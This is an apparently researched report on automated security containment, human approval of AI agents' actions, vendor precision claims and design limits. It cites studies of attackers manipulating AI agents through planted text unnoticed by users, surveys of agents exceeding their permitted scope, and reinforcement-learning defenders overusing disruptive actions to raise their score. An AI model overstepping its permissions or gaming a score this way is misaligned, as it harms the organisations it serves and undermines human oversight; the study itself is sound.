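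A real reviewer may do better than the analysts in the trial, who spent a few minutes on each email and had little at stake. Someone asked to disconnect a payment server would probably take more care. They could also telephone the server's owner and learn that an approved migration is under way, which gives the approval gate an independent source of evidence. A reviewer who only rereads the logs the agent has already read is likely to be misled by the same things.

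The value of requiring human approval therefore depends on what the reviewer can find out in the time available. Approval makes sense before disconnecting a server whose owner answers the phone, but much less sense for a laptop at three in the morning, when the only person available would be judging the same alert from the same data as the automated system.

### Whether to review what the software clears

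Bono argues for leaving the cleared emails unreviewed, because the analysts were reluctant to overrule "harmless" verdicts and people will usually agree with the agent anyway. His own figures make the case less clear, since the Aware analysts still caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared. Counting those would raise the combined recall of agent and analysts from 70% to about 81%.

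Checking the 20 cleared emails in a queue takes 36 minutes at 1.8 minutes each and finds about half a malicious email, or roughly one extra malicious email per 67 minutes of review. An hour is a short time to spend finding an intruder. But if the agent wrongly cleared only one case in 1,000, the same rates would mean about 56 hours of review for each attack found, and few SOCs could spare the time to check everything.

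Hiding the agent's verdict might make the review more effective. If 50 of 1,000 cleared emails were malicious, analysts who can see the verdicts would find 27 of them and raise 133 false alarms, at the Aware group's rates. At the control group's rates, analysts would find about 42 and raise about 330. An SOC would have to decide whether finding about 15 more malicious emails is worth about 200 more false alarms.

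*Trusting the Tool* describes a related method, in which people record their own answer before they see the machine's, and reports that this reduces over-reliance. The method also lets researchers measure automation bias more exactly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, explains that they can count how often wrong advice makes someone abandon a correct answer. Bono could only compare one group with another, because the Aware analysts saw each verdict before they had reached their own.

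### Prompts that people stop reading

The trial's analysts judged 25 emails in under an hour, and people who approve an agent's actions all day may behave differently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they are approving when they must repeatedly click to let an agent continue.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents harming users' files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. Some reports involved both problems. The prompts typically showed the command the agent wanted to run but not how it would affect the files. The reports cover only cases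 that went wrong, so they cannot show how often a prompt prevented damage.

A request to isolate a machine can fail in the same way. The prompt "Isolate host 4417?" doesn't show an analyst that fifty virtual machines run on that host. A better request would include the machine's owner and function, what would stop working, and the evidence of compromise.

Adding more approval prompts does not necessarily make a system safer, because each one uses up some of the reviewer's attention. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants wanted to check an agent's work during a task instead of only at the end, but they were content with fewer checks when the agent was accurate. One said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

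Experience may change how people supervise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. This can work for a programming agent whose edits are easy to reverse, but it works less well for isolating a payment server, because sales lost before anyone intervenes cannot be recovered.

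### Making verdicts easier to check

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data using AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so required extra work, or when they held more favourable views of AI.

Explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they can increase it, and that they help when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with working it out from scratch. If an explanation says that a laptop "shows behaviour consistent with credential theft", the analyst needs a link to evidence, such as the log entry that records the theft, to check it.

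Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, tried to make an agent's work easy to check in a university's security operations centre. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts for 14 months and built an agent that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts a report. Other experienced analysts could use it for the last four months. The agent presented its evidence as a human analyst would, and the researchers later added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Analysts reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time.

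Banstola and colleagues conclude that ease of checking increased adoption more than accuracy alone did. They did not plant errors, so the 90% figure cannot show whether analysts checked the evidence or merely found it convincing. Use was voluntary, so the figure comes from analysts who had chosen to rely on the agent. Because the agent had read-only access, a mistake led only to a wasted investigation. Analysts might be more careful, or less willing to use the agent, if agreeing with it cut a colleague off the network.

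A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual long list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them surer of their answers, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

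*Stuck on Suggestions* found that some studies report greater reliance on automation under time pressure and others report less. An SOC should therefore measure how well its own analysts perform when they must decide quickly whether to approve an action.

### When the agent works against its user

Reviewers also have to cope with agents that an attacker has manipulated. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice. The researchers recruited 303 participants online, mostly well-educated and frequent users of AI, and gave each three ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. They had compromised the agent in every task, and afterwards asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

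Participants noticed something wrong 8.6% of the time when they saw a single notice at the start. A reminder beside every reply raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output looked suspicious raised it to 25%. Fewer could describe the problem correctly, from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the alert. An approval request also interrupts the analyst, so it may help in the same way but still leave most problems undetected.

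Interrupting participants with an alert helped most when the problem was easy to check. In a web-search task, the alert raised the detection rate from 9.8% to 50%. In a travel-booking task that required a detailed comparison, the rate rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Some participants who missed the problem took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected, and so trusted it more.

The study's numbers warrant some caution. Li and colleagues say they randomly assigned about 100 people to each type of warning, but their results list 183, 60 and 60. They also count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, so the lower percentages may be shares of tasks rather than people. Their claim that technical experts are easier to deceive rests largely on a difference between 6.8% and 9.6%, which is too small to be convincing in groups of this size.

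*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller experiment on security advice. Fifteen people, none of them security professionals, used a chatbot to set up a work laptop. The chatbot gave sound advice for three tasks and then harmful advice for two. Eight participants followed all of the harmful advice and four followed some of it.

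Several participants rated the chatbot's advice as untrustworthy but followed it anyway. One, who knew nothing about firewalls, followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". Participants were best at resisting advice that contradicted what they already knew, such as an instruction to switch off the automatic screen lock. The experiment made it hard to resist, because participants were told to act on the chatbot's advice and had no internet access to check it. A junior analyst asked to approve an unfamiliar action at night may similarly doubt the verdict but have no way to check it.

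### What security teams say they allow

Surveys can show how much authority organisations say they give to software, though the answers depend heavily on the wording. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on a survey by SANS, a security training organisation, of 536 IT and security professionals whose organisations were using AI or planning to. The report has a commercial sponsor, and Bromiley works for a security company. Of the organisations, 41% used generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, and 39% used it informally, with no policy.

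One question close to the subject of automatic containment was about how confident respondents were in security decisions that AI makes with no person involved. Respondents could select any number of the domains below.

| Domain | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Threat classification | 49% |
| Vulnerability prioritisation | 40% |
| Incident response | 37% |
| Alert triage | 37% |
| Confirming a real threat | 30% |
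| Detecting unusual behaviour | 29% |

The 37% is not the share of professionals who would let AI isolate machines unsupervised. Respondents were asked how confident they were, but a tick shows only that they had some confidence. "Incident response" could mean isolating a server or drafting a summary of what happened. More people ticked incident response than confirming a real threat, which is odd because software that isolates a machine by itself has to do both.

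About two-thirds of respondents said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. These figures cover only the mistakes teams discovered. One respondent wrote that their team tends to "treat our AI as a digital intern and check its work".

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 about the AI agents in their organisations. When an agent exceeds its permitted scope, 38% require human approval for the action, 24% require a log entry and 11% block the action automatically. Token Security, which sells products for controlling AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

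Blocking a company's own agent is usually a mild form of containment, since a mistake interrupts a task that someone can restart. Even so, few organisations do it without human approval. Their caution is partly justified if agents often overstep for innocent reasons. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a separate survey commissioned by the security vendor Zenity, 53% of organisations said their agents had exceeded their intended permissions.

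In the January survey, 53% of organisations say their agents act alone on low-risk tasks but need human review for riskier ones, while 13% say they run agents with full autonomy. The first approach broadly matches review to risk, but it assumes that the review works. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the full report on the survey, 59% monitor their agents mostly at intervals. That is too infrequent when the software acts at once and a person has to reverse its mistakes.

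### What people say and what they do

The experiments give reason to doubt that the careful checking survey respondents describe works as well as they think. In Li and colleagues' study, 76% of participants said beforehand that they often double-checked AI output. They noticed 8.3% of the attacks, compared with 8.2% for those who said they checked less often. Participants' confidence in spotting problems made no detectable difference either. The Cloud Security Alliance found a similar mismatch in organisations: 68% were highly confident that they knew which agents they were running, but 82% had discovered an unknown one in the past year.

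Professional analysts in the phishing trial did better than Li's participants, catching 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had cleared. But finding malicious emails was their whole task, and they knew how often the agent was wrong, while Li's participants were trying to get something else done. An SOC analyst who approves an isolation between other jobs is probably somewhere between the two groups.

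Many SOCs could not give their analysts the accuracy figures that Bono gave his analysts. In the SANS survey, 45% of respondents said they measured an AI tool's success by the time and money it saved. Only 37% tracked its precision, 25% its recall and 17% its false-positive rate.

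## Deployed systems: claimed precision, response times and failures

A security operations centre that does not measure its own tools' precision has to rely on what vendors publish. Microsoft claims a precision of at least 99% for attack disruption, the part of its Defender security suite that contains machines and accounts without prior human approval. The figure comes from real customers' networks, which makes it more relevant than one from a simulation, but Microsoft itself decides which verdicts were right.

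### How attack disruption chooses an action

Microsoft says attack disruption works in three stages. It first combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, a record of everything one attacker appears to have done. An unusual login, a new email-forwarding rule and a burst of file changes may each be innocent, but if all three happen on one account within ten minutes, an attack is much more likely, unless they share an innocent cause.

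The software then works out which machines and accounts the attacker controls. It can get this wrong even when it has correctly detected an attack. For example, if an intruder on a laptop tries to log in to a file server and fails, the server is part of the incident, but isolating it would be a wrongful containment.

Finally, the software chooses an action. If an intruder is using a stolen account, it can disable the account or make protected machines reject it. That is not enough when malicious code is already running on an employee's laptop, so Microsoft added automatic host isolation, which entered preview (a trial release) in May 2026. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that isolation applies only to workstations and ends automatically after a set period. If the attacker is using a machine that Defender does not manage,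 attack disruption can block that machine's network address. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) announced this option on Microsoft's Defender blog.

Many companies keep their accounts in Active Directory and copy them to Entra ID. Attack disruption disables both copies, so an employee loses access to both the office network and cloud services. A preview version can also act on accounts in Okta and Amazon Web Services.

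Microsoft argues that innocent events are rarer on servers that the whole network depends on, so any detection there is more likely to be a real attack. This is the base-rate argument from earlier, and it is sound if attacks on those servers are not rarer to the same degree. But it concerns only p, and a mistake on a sign-in server does far more harm than one on a laptop. That is presumably why the software blocks only part of such a server's traffic.

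### Tests, exclusions and reversals

Microsoft tests all new detectors in audit mode, then releases them gradually and keeps only those that meet its quality requirements. Staff watch for anomalies around the clock. A gradual release limits the damage from a faulty detector if the fault appears early. It offers less protection against a fault triggered by a rare event, such as a yearly data migration, because the detector may have reached every customer before the event occurs.

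Microsoft runs this audit mode, and a customer may want its own. In *Disable Defender for Identity Automation*, a post on Microsoft's forum, the administrator mtcsb (2024) asked how to deploy a Defender product so that it would only detect attacks. The administrator had found no way to switch off every automatic response or to exempt users in bulk. According to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, a customer must open a support case to opt out altogether. The customer still receives alerts after opting out, but the software takes no action. An SOC could use those alerts as a local audit mode, though it would have no automatic containment in the meantime.

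Customers can also exempt particular users, network addresses or groups of devices. Microsoft advises against this, and exempting a group of devices also affects Defender's automatic investigation and repair of them.

According to Microsoft's configuration guide, the intermediate "semi" levels of automation for device groups allow attack disruption to act without manual approval. Microsoft describes one of these levels as requiring approval for all remediation actions, so an administrator might choose it, wrongly expecting it to require approval before isolation. To exempt the group from automatic containment, the administrator has to choose "no automated response".

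Reversing an action is simple if the SOC knows about it. The incident page shows a banner and labels each contained machine or account, and Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains how an analyst can release it from there. Other software can also reverse an action by accident. Microsoft warns that if a company runs a script to regularly check that every current employee has a working account, the script could reactivate an account that attack disruption has just disabled, while the attacker is still using it.

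### What the 99% measures

If a precision of 99% applied to every type of action at every customer, it would exceed all three thresholds in the earlier invented examples, including the 83% for revoking everyone's credentials. The significance of the figure therefore depends largely on what Microsoft counts when calculating it.

Microsoft measures precision per detector hit, meaning each time a detector fires, and one hit can lead to several containments. Suppose attack disruption responds to 100 incidents and disables five accounts in each. If 99 of the incidents are real attacks, the detector's precision is 99%. But if one of the five accounts disabled in each real attack belongs to an uninvolved user, only 396 of the 500 disabled accounts, or 79%, were compromised. Microsoft's overview gives no separate precision figure for accounts or machines.

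Microsoft uses machine-learning models, correlation across its products and expert classification to assess whether an action was correct. Attack disruption also uses models and correlation to decide when to act, so the assessment may repeat its mistakes. For example, if 50 of 1,000 actions are wrong but the assessment identifies only 10 of them, the measured precision is 99% and the true precision is 95%. Experts can prevent this by investigating cases independently, but Microsoft does not say how many cases they examine or how often they disagree with the models.

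The overview does not define a false positive either. If a company hires testers to attack its own network and Defender disables the account they are using, it has correctly recognised an attack technique, but there was no intruder. Microsoft could reasonably count this as a success, while the company would probably call it a mistake.

Precision also does not count the attacks that the software missed, and the overview gives no figure for recall. A vendor can keep precision high by acting only on obvious cases. This is a reasonable policy for automatic containment, but the customer still needs people to handle everything else.

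Even a low error rate produces many errors at Microsoft's scale. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Contained 120,000 & Saved 180,000 Devices From Cyberattack* reports Microsoft's claim that it contained 120,000 compromised accounts in six months. If 1% of those containments were wrongful, that would be 1,200 errors, or about 46 a week. The harm depends on whose account is contained and when. Locking out a student during the holidays does little harm, but locking out a payroll administrator the day before payday could delay everyone's wages.

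Whether customers later re-enable a disabled account is weak evidence of precision. Microsoft says in *Level up your defense* (eyalh, 2025), another post on the Defender blog, that customers re-enable most disabled accounts after investigating. They would do this whether the account had been compromised and was now safe or had never been compromised. In one example, customers had not re-enabled 44% of the accounts two weeks later, and Microsoft suggests that nobody needed them any more. It counts this as a benefit, since an attacker can't reuse a disabled account. But nobody would complain if such an account were disabled wrongly, so these cases could also make precision look higher than it is.

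### QNET and the 128 seconds

Microsoft illustrates automatic isolation with an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security operations centre that relies on Defender for the first five minutes of a serious incident. Microsoft's account, published in August 2026, gives this timeline.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:30–09:22 | A user opens a malicious file, which starts mshta.exe and fetches more code |
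| 09:23:20 | The fetched code runs, and two detection engines raise alerts within a second |
| 09:25:02 | Attack disruption decides to isolate the laptop |
| 09:25:16 | The isolation command starts |
| 09:25:28 | Isolation is complete |

The software isolated the machine 128 seconds after the first detection. It spent 102 of those seconds analysing the alerts and choosing an action, 14 starting the command and 12 carrying it out. It chose isolation because malicious code was running on a single machine and there was no sign that the attacker had moved to another. Microsoft reports no malicious activity after the isolation, which was complete before an analyst took over.

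The post gives two different times for the start of the attack. Its timeline says the user opened the file between 08:30 and 09:22, but its table of attack techniques puts this at about 09:23:20. If the table is right, Defender detected the attack almost immediately. If the timeline is right, the malicious file had been open for between 3 and 55 minutes when isolation was complete, and the 128 seconds cover only the end of that period.

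It is also unclear how much of the attack the isolation prevented. In Microsoft's timeline, mshta.exe had already fetched a second stage, which was running by 09:23:20. Microsoft reports only that no further stages appeared after isolation. This contradicts CyberExperts' *128 seconds to disruption* (2026), which says, citing Microsoft, that the second stage never arrived. The code already running had at least two minutes to steal passwords from the machine. The results list no theft, but they don't mention a search for one.

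Microsoft says that waiting for a person could have let the attacker steal credentials and establish a lasting presence. This is plausible, but nobody can observe what the attacker would have done. CyberExperts says that an attack may already have spread if a person takes 20 minutes to contain it. It also calls the case study a best case because a vendor chose it.

The two alerts are also weaker evidence than they seem. Microsoft calls the detection engines independent, but both fired in the same second in response to the same burst of activity, so an unusual but legitimate script might have triggered both. That matters little for a single workstation, where the threshold in the earlier example was 1%. QNET is therefore a reasonable example of automatically isolating a laptop, but it isn't evidence about whether the same software should disable an administrator's account.

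### Blackpoint and the shortage of outside figures

Blackpoint's agent disables hijacked Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. The company's announcement, as reported by Help Net Security, gives a fastest response time of 21 seconds and an average of under two minutes, but doesn't specify whether these are measured from the attacker's login or from the first alert. If they are measured from the first alert, an attacker could have been reading someone's email for an hour before the 21 seconds began.

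Blackpoint says it rigorously validated the agent and that the agent acts only on high-confidence threats, but it gives no error rate. If the company validated the agent by measuring its agreement with the analysts whose decisions it learned from, the agent could score well while repeating their mistakes.

Microsoft has published more detail about another product, the Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, which looks for attacks that other detectors missed. The agent raises alerts but does not contain attacks itself. Security Point Break (2026), a security blog, lists the agent's results from 120 days of use.

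| System | Speed | Precision | Cases behind the precision figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack disruption | 128 seconds in one chosen case | 99% or higher | Not published |
| Blackpoint's agent | Under 2 minutes on average, 21 seconds at best | Not published | Not published |
| Dynamic Threat Detection Agent | Median of 28 minutes | 80.1% | 1,088 graded alerts from 208 organisations |

The third system's lower precision does not make it worse, because it looks for subtler attacks and a false alert only takes up an analyst's time. About 217 of its 1,088 alerts were false. For alerts about an attacker's first entry, precision was 72.9% (86 true alerts and 32 false ones), with a plausible range of 64% to 80%. An SOC can see from this that the agent is less reliable at the start of an attack, when isolating a laptop would be most useful. The 99% figure for attack disruption is harder to assess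 because it has no such breakdown.

None of the three sets of figures comes from an outside party. MITRE, a US non-profit, tests security products against simulated attacks, but Microsoft said MITRE's 2024 test of how well products block attacks did not mirror realistic threats. Microsoft may be right, since the method differed from MITRE's end-to-end attack simulation. But a customer who accepts that objection still has only Microsoft's own measurements to rely on.

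A customer can gather its own figures by using Microsoft's log queries to list contained machines and users, then comparing the lists with what its investigations later found. The query for disabled accounts also returns accounts that staff disabled by hand through Defender, so the customer would have to separate those out first.

### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

In April 2025, a mistake inside Microsoft locked users out of their accounts at many organisations within a few hours. The system involved was Entra ID Protection (which rates the risk that someone has stolen an account), not attack disruption. No attacker seems to have been involved.

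BleepingComputer's *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap* reproduces an advisory that explains the cause. On Friday 18 April, Microsoft discovered that it had been storing refresh tokens for a small percentage of users in its internal logs, which should have held only information about the tokens. A refresh token can give access to an account, so Microsoft corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens. This was a sensible precaution and by itself would only have required the affected users to sign in again.

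But invalidating the tokens also triggered Entra ID Protection alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked, and those alerts led to automatic lockouts. One user received an error code that refers to conditional access policies, the rules an organisation sets for who may sign in. Where these policies caused the lockouts, they blocked legitimate users under a rule someone had written earlier to stop attackers with stolen passwords.

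*An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) is a first-hand record of an automated revocation. At 05:00:42 UTC on Saturday 19 April, an automatic process added an application called MACE Credential Revocation to the writer's organisation. At 05:01, the application invalidated his refresh tokens. He then could not sign in to Teams because Entra listed his account as at risk from "leaked credentials". He suspected a false alarm but reset his password, which unblocked the account. Microsoft's service health dashboard showed no problem with Entra.

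Many administrators blamed the new application, which had appeared minutes before the alerts. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* still names it as the cause and attributes that explanation to Microsoft, but the advisory it quotes does not mention the application. Both explanations may be partly right. MACE stands for Microsoft Account Compromise Exchange, a part of Entra that distributes notices of leaked credentials. If Microsoft used MACE to invalidate the tokens as a precaution, Entra might have treated this as a notice of leaked credentials. The log entries fit this explanation, but Microsoft has not confirmed it.

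The accounts also differ on the date. According to Microsoft's advisory, the alerts went out between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April, a day later than the log entries. Field Effect's *Issue in Microsoft's "leaked credentials" feature triggers widespread lockouts* (2025) dates the start of the problem to the evening of 18 April. Microsoft probably gave the right hours but the wrong day. 04:00 UTC on 19 April was 9 p.m. on 18 April on the US west coast, so Field Effect's date would be consistent with the log.

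There was evidence that the alerts were wrong. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* quotes an administrator who saw about half a dozen accounts go from no risk to high risk without any suspicious sign-ins. The accounts had little in common, and all required a second proof of identity at login. Petri adds that the lockouts affected people who sign in without a password, whose passwords were unlikely to have leaked. The automatic response did not use any of this evidence. Requiring a second, independent sign of compromise would have prevented many of the lockouts, but would also have delayed the response to a real leak.

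A single customer could not easily have seen the common cause, because only Microsoft could see all the alerts at once. The writer at Office 365 for IT Pros had one blocked account, which looks like an ordinary security problem. Administrators recognised the pattern by comparing notes on Reddit, while some users received other explanations, including a regional outage that nobody had reported. A limit on how many accounts the software may lock in one organisation would not have helped where only one or a few were affected.

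Microsoft told administrators to mark the affected users as safe, which restored their access. Petri recommends checking when Entra last updated each user's risk and clearing only accounts flagged in this incident. Clearing the whole list might have let a real attacker back in.

Most of these articles draw on the same Reddit thread and advisory, so they are less independent than their number suggests. Only Office 365 for IT Pros adds its own logs. The articles establish what happened fairly well, but not how many people it affected. Microsoft gave no total and promised affected customers a fuller review.

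### A correct containment mistaken for an attack

Automatic containment can cause trouble even when it is justified. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that in spring 2025 an employee entered a password on a phishing site. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several machines.

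The organisation's analysts did not realise that Defender had done this. They saw one account fail and then restrictions appear on one machine after another, which looked like an intruder moving through the network. They called in the security leadership for an emergency response before investigation showed that Defender was responsible.

Microsoft would presumably count this case as a success, because the account was compromised and the software stopped the attack quickly. But the organisation still had to handle the emergency. In the threshold rule, this disruption reduces B, the benefit of acting at once, and an organisation that counts only the harm from wrongful containment will overlook it. At QNET, by contrast, an analyst found a contained machine with a complete timeline. Defender marks disrupted incidents with a tag and a banner, but these help only if the analyst opens the incident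 page before drawing conclusions from other things that have stopped working. CyberExperts advises companies to prepare both the SOC and the help desk for users whose machines Defender has isolated.

### Provoking the defence

Enriquez (2026), who had witnessed the 2025 incident, examined whether an attacker could turn automatic containment against the organisation it protects. His SANS Institute research paper, *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, reports that in a small test organisation, false signals of an attack led Defender's automatic response to disable the organisation's own accounts, including an administrator's.

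The earlier tests with planted text concerned language models. Enriquez's result suggests that a similar tactic can work against a commercial product that is not run by a language-model agent. The result shows that such an outage is possible, but his test organisation was small, so it does not show how often the tactic would succeed against a large company whose administrators had set exclusions.

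The 99% figure may not reflect this risk. When someone deliberately imitates an attack, the detector is right in one sense to report hostile activity, and Microsoft might count the detection as a true positive. The mistake is the response, which causes the disruption the attacker wanted. A system could therefore keep a very high measured precision while an attacker used it to shut a company down.

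Microsoft declined to comment on the research when CSO Online asked, but recommended keeping attack disruption on because opting out "materially increases risk" from attacks in which a few extra minutes can matter. It also said customers can exempt users, devices and network addresses, and can reverse any action. These options help with ordinary mistakes but are less reassuring for the failure Enriquez describes, because reversing an action requires someone to sign in, and the response may have disabled the accounts of the people who would do it.

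Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute, told CSO Online that automatic response matters most to organisations with too few security staff, but that it needs careful tuning. If left unconfigured, he said, it could let attackers delay the response by disrupting administrators' accounts. Understaffed organisations are also likely to have the least time to configure it safely.

### Weighing vendor statistics against case reports

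Vendor statistics cover far more actions than any case report, and only a vendor can collect them across many customers. They can show that ordinary mistakes are rare. But they depend on the vendor's own definitions, and the vendor has a commercial reason to prefer definitions that make the product look good. Without falsifying anything, it can count detectors instead of accounts, or publish precision without recall.

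Success stories are weaker evidence of how often a product works, because even a much less reliable product could supply a few. If Defender contained 120,000 accounts in six months and one in a thousand made a good story, Microsoft would have 120 to choose from. Besides QNET, Microsoft (2026) describes stopping ransomware at an educational institution with a couple of thousand devices. An earlier post describes an attack in which servers protected by Defender survived while attackers encrypted servers running a competitor's product. This comparison is more informative than a single success because both sets of servers faced the same attack, but Microsoft selected this case too, and the servers may have differed in other ways.

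Reports of failures have the opposite bias. Journalists cover a lockout that affects many organisations, but not one in which a single employee loses a morning's work. Companies also have little reason to publish their own mistakes. The number of published failures therefore cannot be used to estimate an error rate, but the reports do show how failures develop. A precision figure would not have shown that invalidating tokens would trigger leak alerts, or that analysts would mistake a containment for an intrusion.

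The two kinds of evidence also cover different risks, because an average over an ordinary period leaves out rare failures with a single cause. Suppose a vendor's software takes 20,000 actions a month with 99% precision, which means 200 wrongful containments a month, or 9,600 over four years. Then one faulty update causes 10,000 more in a single morning, faster than help desks can reverse them. That morning more than doubles the four-year total of wrongful containments, but precision over the four years falls only to 98%. About a third of all actions in the month of the fault are wrongful, while precision in every other month is still 99%.

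## Designs: limits built into the action

A faulty update that could make the software isolate 10,000 machines in a morning does far less damage if the software can isolate only 50 an hour, or if each isolation expires automatically. Such limits reduce the harm from false alarms, whatever their cause. They also restrict the response to real attacks, so each limit lets some attacks through.

### Narrow scope

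When AWS, Amazon's cloud business, learns that someone has stolen or exposed a customer's credentials, it can attach a quarantine policy that denies the user certain actions. AWS designed the policy to limit fraudulent charges without disrupting what the customer already has running. If a shop's ordering program uses the leaked key, it can probably keep taking orders under the policy, but revoking the key would stop it.

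Clark (2024), writing for the security company Sysdig in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, reports that AWS automatically applies this policy to live accounts' keys that it finds in public code on GitHub. Clark also reports that AWS added about 29 actions to the policy's list of blocked actions in October 2024. Until then, an intruder with a quarantined key could still attempt any of them.

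A narrow action depends on knowing where the intruder is. *Survivor* (2019) proposed restricting only the compromised service on a machine. That fails if the intruder has already moved to another service on the machine, while isolating the whole machine would still work.

A design can also limit which actions an agent may request. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) gives each language-model agent a manifest file listing its permitted actions. Ordinary code checks the agent's final report and rejects anything not on the list. Text planted by an attacker could still make the agent request a permitted action against the wrong target. Barbieri and colleagues plan to reject targets that do not appear in the evidence the agent retrieved, but for now they check this only after the run.

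In 18 trials of an emulated ransomware attack, two agents could only block network connections. They stopped the attack in 13 trials, between 26 and 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt. In one trial, the attacker's server shared an address with the network's monitoring system. The agent blocked only the attacker's port, so monitoring could continue.

In four of the five failures, the model analysed the attack but did not finish with a report in the strict format required, so the code did nothing. One of those models had written eight reports along the way but left out the last one. In all five failures, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files. A company using this design should send rejected reports straight to an analyst. The trials all contained an attack, so they don't show how often the agents would block innocent traffic.

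### Automatic expiry

Expiry limits the harm from a wrongful containment that nobody notices. Suppose isolating the payment server costs 50,000 immediately in failed transactions and another 100,000 for every hour it lasts. A wrongful isolation of three and a half hours then costs 400,000, as in the earlier example. If the isolation expires after 30 minutes, it costs 100,000, and the threshold for acting falls from 67% to 33%.

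That calculation holds only if a shorter isolation prevents just as much harm. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) describes a simulated defender that isolates a machine and later reconnects it. The attacker's session is still there because the defender never removed it. If letting the isolation expire reduced the harm prevented on the payment server from 200,000 to 50,000, the threshold would be back at 67%.

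A time limit on isolation only helps if someone deals with the machine before the limit expires. If the software isolates a laptop at three in the morning and the first analyst arrives at eight, a one-hour limit is too short. Microsoft's five-day limit on contained accounts allows for a weekend, but an innocent owner could lose several days' work if nobody looks at the case. An intruder who learns the limit can also wait for it to expire.

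Some actions cannot sensibly expire. Reversing a password reset after a day would mean bringing back the old password, which the attacker may know.

### Caps on actions per hour

A cap limits the damage when a single fault causes many errors. With a cap of 50 isolations an hour, the faulty rule that flagged 2,000 clean laptops in the earlier example costs 25,000 in the first hour instead of 1 million, and someone has time to notice the fault. But in a real outbreak of the same size, the cap would leave 1,950 suspect laptops connected after the first hour.

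Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, tested caps on agents' actions in CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated company network that five software agents defend for 500 steps. Silva allowed the agents up to 50 restorations, 20 firewall changes and 10 responses without visible evidence of an attack per run. A restoration takes a machine offline while the software rebuilds it.

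Agents trained only to maximise their security score exceeded the restoration limit in every run, averaging between 311 and 430 restorations depending on the training method. One method averaged 355.4, but when Silva added penalties for disruption and blocked disruptive actions once the limit was reached, the average fell to 15.5 and only 0.3% of runs exceeded the limit. A more elaborate version averaged 48.2 and exceeded it in 13.8% of runs. Because the block starts only once the limit is reached, several agents acting in the same step could still exceed it. It would be safer to count each action against the limit before it runs.

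An average of 15.5 is far below 50, so the penalties in training must have taught the agents to hold back. A company that buys a finished product usually can't retrain it. Without similar penalties in its training, the product would keep isolating machines until it hit the cap, which would then block the next action however strong the evidence for it.

An attacker can use up the limit by provoking 50 isolations of unimportant laptops before touching the payment server. Separate limits for laptops and servers would make this harder, as would alerting an analyst when half the limit is used. Only the vendor can set a useful cap on errors that are few at each company but occur across many, like the Entra lockouts.

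### Protected accounts and machines

Cutting off some machines and accounts would be so disruptive that a company may forbid the software to touch them. The clearest candidates are sign-in servers, the servers that translate names into network addresses (DNS), and the accounts of administrators who would have to undo a mistake. Exempting the administrators' accounts prevents the kind of lockout that Enriquez provoked.

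*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a system that repairs slow or faulty services on a computing cluster and has a list of forbidden targets. A language model can propose repairs, but ordinary code checks the list, and the model cannot remove a target from it, whatever reasoning it gives.

Exempting the most valuable accounts leaves them without an automatic defence. An intruder who takes over an exempt administrator's account can use it until a person responds. Even if only 20 of 10,000 accounts are exempt, an attacker may need just one of them.

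A company can reduce this gap by forbidding only the drastic actions. For example, the software could be allowed to end an administrator's session, which forces a new sign-in, but not to disable the account. The company can also keep one or two emergency accounts that nobody uses for daily work, and exempt only those. People rarely have an innocent reason to sign in to such an account, so any use justifies calling an analyst at once.

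### Which actions count as reversible

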